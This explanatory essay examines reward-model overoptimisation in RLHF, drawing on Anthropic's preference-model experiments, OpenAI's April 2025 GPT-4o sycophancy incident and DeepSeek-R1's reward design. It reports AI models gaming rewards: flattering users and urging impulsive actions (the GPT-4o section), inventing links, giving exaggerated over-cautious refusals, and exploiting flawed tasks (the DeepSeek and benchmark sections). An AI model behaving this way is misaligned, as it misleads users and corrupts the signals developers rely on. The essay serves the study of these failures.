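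To detect overoptimisation without collecting new ratings, the team split the comparisons in half and fitted a separate preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) to each half. They trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's were higher. Larger preference models were more robust, and training against small ones eventually produced policies that a 52-billion-parameter model scored poorly.

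Like refitting on fresh labels, the test can detect errors caused by chance but can miss any bias that the crowdworkers share. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may fail in the same way. They also limited answers in this experiment to 32 tokens, which left little room to exploit a preference for length. The real divergence could therefore begin earlier than the test suggests. But a gap between the two scores doesn't prove that quality fell, because the second score can still be rising, only more slowly than the first.

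In the same runs, the preference model's score rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the distance that Gao and colleagues later used for their curves. Bai and colleagues explain this by arguing that when a policy changes slightly, its reward changes in proportion to the size of the change, and its KL in proportion to the square of that size. They infer that the policy stays within this small-change region for most of training.

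That inference is doubtful, because the earlier example with normally distributed rewards gives a straight line at any distance. With gold variance 1 and error variance $s^2$, eliminating $\beta$ from its formulas leaves

$$\text{proxy gain}=\sqrt{2(1+s^2)\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Noise makes this line steeper. A policy that exploits random errors gains proxy reward faster per unit of distance than one trained on perfect scores, so a developer watching the line would not see the problem.

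Little in these runs anchored the policy to its starting point apart from PPO's limit on each update. The KL coefficient was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 points. A lead of 0.1 points gives a response a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. Bai and colleagues say the penalty may have been unnecessary.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

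Anthropic's crowdworkers also compared snapshots of a policy from different stages of training. The policy's ratings improved a great deal, but by less than the preference model predicted. A significant part of the shortfall arose because the policy, in training, added a single reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' tests the competing models wrote all the replies. Even on the same conversations, the preference model's scores did not fully match the crowdworkers' judgements. This is the milder of the two failures, in which the proxy overestimates the improvement but quality still rises.

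Bai and colleagues used a 52-billion-parameter preference model for best-of-$n$ sampling. Crowdworkers preferred the responses selected with higher values of $n$, up to 64, the largest value tested.

A clearer failure appeared in an earlier stage of the project. Many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their data collection. For harmful requests, crowdworkers had picked the *more* harmful reply, so the comparisons contained many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful refusals. The policy's harmlessness score had reached the upper tail of the scores in the data, where the preference model had little data to learn from. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

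Newer comparison data also helped. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' replies and another on the same number of comparisons, with one third from best-of-n sampling and one third from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is the best human evidence for updating the reward model as the policy changes, which Gao and colleagues predicted would help but did not test.

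Human ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. Bai and colleagues note that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A reward model that reproduced those choices perfectly would score very well on held-out comparisons, but it would teach the policy to invent links.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure in a deployed model has a similar cause. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published that week, attributed this behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

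OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The company trains on several reward signals, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

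A small change in how rewards are weighted can be enough to favour flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 on user ratings. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 points worse overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points better. Under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$, the first weighting multiplies the reference policy's odds of flattery by 0.37 and the second by 7.4. A stronger penalty with $\beta=0.5$ would reduce the second factor to 1.5, but training would still favour flattery.

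OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the case shows how many people a consistent error in a reward can reach. Random noise in ratings doesn't explain the error well, because accidental clicks weaken the signal without favouring flattery.

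It is much weaker evidence about overoptimisation. OpenAI published no curve of reward against quality and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, saying only that it had "likely" amplified the shift. Whether quality fell also depends on the standard used. If gold reward means what people prefer at the moment of reading, the small trial suggests that the update may have *raised* it. The harm appears only when one judges the answers by what serves people over a longer period. A reward model that fitted immediate reactions better, or had less random error, could have made the flattery worse.

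Neither account mentions a KL penalty or any other anchor, so we can't tell from this episode whether one failed. If the reference policy flattered less than the updated model, a tighter anchor would presumably have limited the increase in flattery, along with any improvements from the update.

### Preference rewards in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited its use of learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model, describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was trained entirely with rule-based rewards. One rule checked the final answer to a maths problem or ran code against tests, and another checked the format of the response. DeepSeek left learned reward models out of reasoning training because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them is expensive.

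The released model needed to be pleasant to talk to as well, and no rule can check that. Preference rewards were included only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second stage of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, more steps with those rewards may lead to reward hacking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), preference rewards were also left until late because the earlier stages had by then made the model's reasoning robust enough.

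Four hundred steps is far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400, but it is not a small amount of optimisation. If the second stage kept the first stage's batch size of 512 answers, it used about 205,000 answers in those steps, some of them to reasoning problems. In Bai and colleagues' very different set-up, the two preference models began to diverge after about 150,000 answers.

DeepSeek based the helpfulness reward on judgements by its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared 66,000 pairs of answers. The model judged each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, which averages out some random error and any preference for the first answer. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average preference, and kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall. Matching lengths addresses a consistent bias that repeated judgements would not remove. Dropping close pairs probably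 makes the labels less noisy, but it also removes the kind of comparison that Sun and colleagues found most informative about the size of reward differences.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the earlier model's preference data included the reasoning that led to each reward as well as the reward itself. The report says this further precaution helps to reduce reward hacking on some tasks.

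After the second stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the score on ArenaHard rose from 75.6% to 92.3%. Both benchmarks use a language model to judge chat answers. Scores in mathematics changed little. DeepSeek had collected its preference pairs with ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward and the benchmark could easily both favour answers that people wouldn't. The chat scores are therefore weak evidence of how human raters would have judged the answers.

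*DeepSeek-R1* used supervised data and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing. It describes going further as an open problem.

### Training without a KL penalty

DeepSeek kept a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, and replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 steps. R1-Zero therefore had 26 successive reference policies. In the exact theory of reference resets, 26 rounds with a coefficient of 0.001 are equivalent to one round with a coefficient of about 0.00004. Several later recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty completely.

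The main reason to do so is that a learned reward model becomes less reliable away from its training data, while a program that compares a number with the correct answer works equally well however far the policy has moved.

The penalty also does more harm when the reward is correct. In an earlier example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 stopped a rare answer, overrated by one point, from dominating the policy's outputs. If a reliable rule had given that point to a rare correct solution to a hard problem, the stronger penalty would have suppressed it just as much.

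Long answers add a practical difficulty, because the KL of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If a policy differs from the reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the KL is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 100 nats for a 10,000-token one. R1-Zero's answers grew much longer during training, as its developers wanted. Computing the penalty also requires running a second large model on every sampled answer.

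None of this evidence supports dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference policy when the reward is a learned preference model, as Wang and colleagues do in their regret method. In Ackermann and colleagues' maths experiment, the penalty helped when an unreliable model judged the answers, but not when a rule judged them.

Rule-based rewards have weaknesses too. R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning because nothing in its reward discouraged this. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with ROUGE, a fixed formula that measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their learned reward models. A rule protects against overoptimisation only if satisfying it is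 close to what the developer wants, as it is when the rule checks the answer to a maths problem but not when it measures word overlap.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models that use software tools exploit flaws in their tasks. It compares R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining, and links R1-Zero's mostly reinforcement-learning training to more reward hacking. The comparison is observational, because the models' later training differs in many ways. Still, it suggests that learning from rule-checked rewards doesn't stop a model from exploiting badly designed tasks later.

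### What developers disclose

The published details vary a great deal:

| Model | Source of the preference reward | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarisers (2020) | Contractors' comparisons | KL coefficient 0.05; final KL of 14 and 18 nats |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Crowdworkers' comparisons | KL coefficient 0.001; KL usually below 100 nats |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek-V3's comparisons, in the last 400 steps | KL coefficient 0.001; reference replaced every 400 steps |
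| GPT-4o update (2025) | Several signals, including users' thumbs ratings | Not stated in either OpenAI account |

The first two projects both used Bradley-Terry scores directly as rewards, so their coefficients are roughly comparable. Anthropic's penalty was about 50 times weaker than the other project's. DeepSeek's coefficient is on a different scale because its algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers.

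OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update also leave out the weight of each reward signal and how far the model moved from its starting point. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the company optimised a reasonable reward too hard or optimised a bad one by an ordinary amount. A tighter anchor or earlier stopping would help in the first case, but the second requires a change in the reward.
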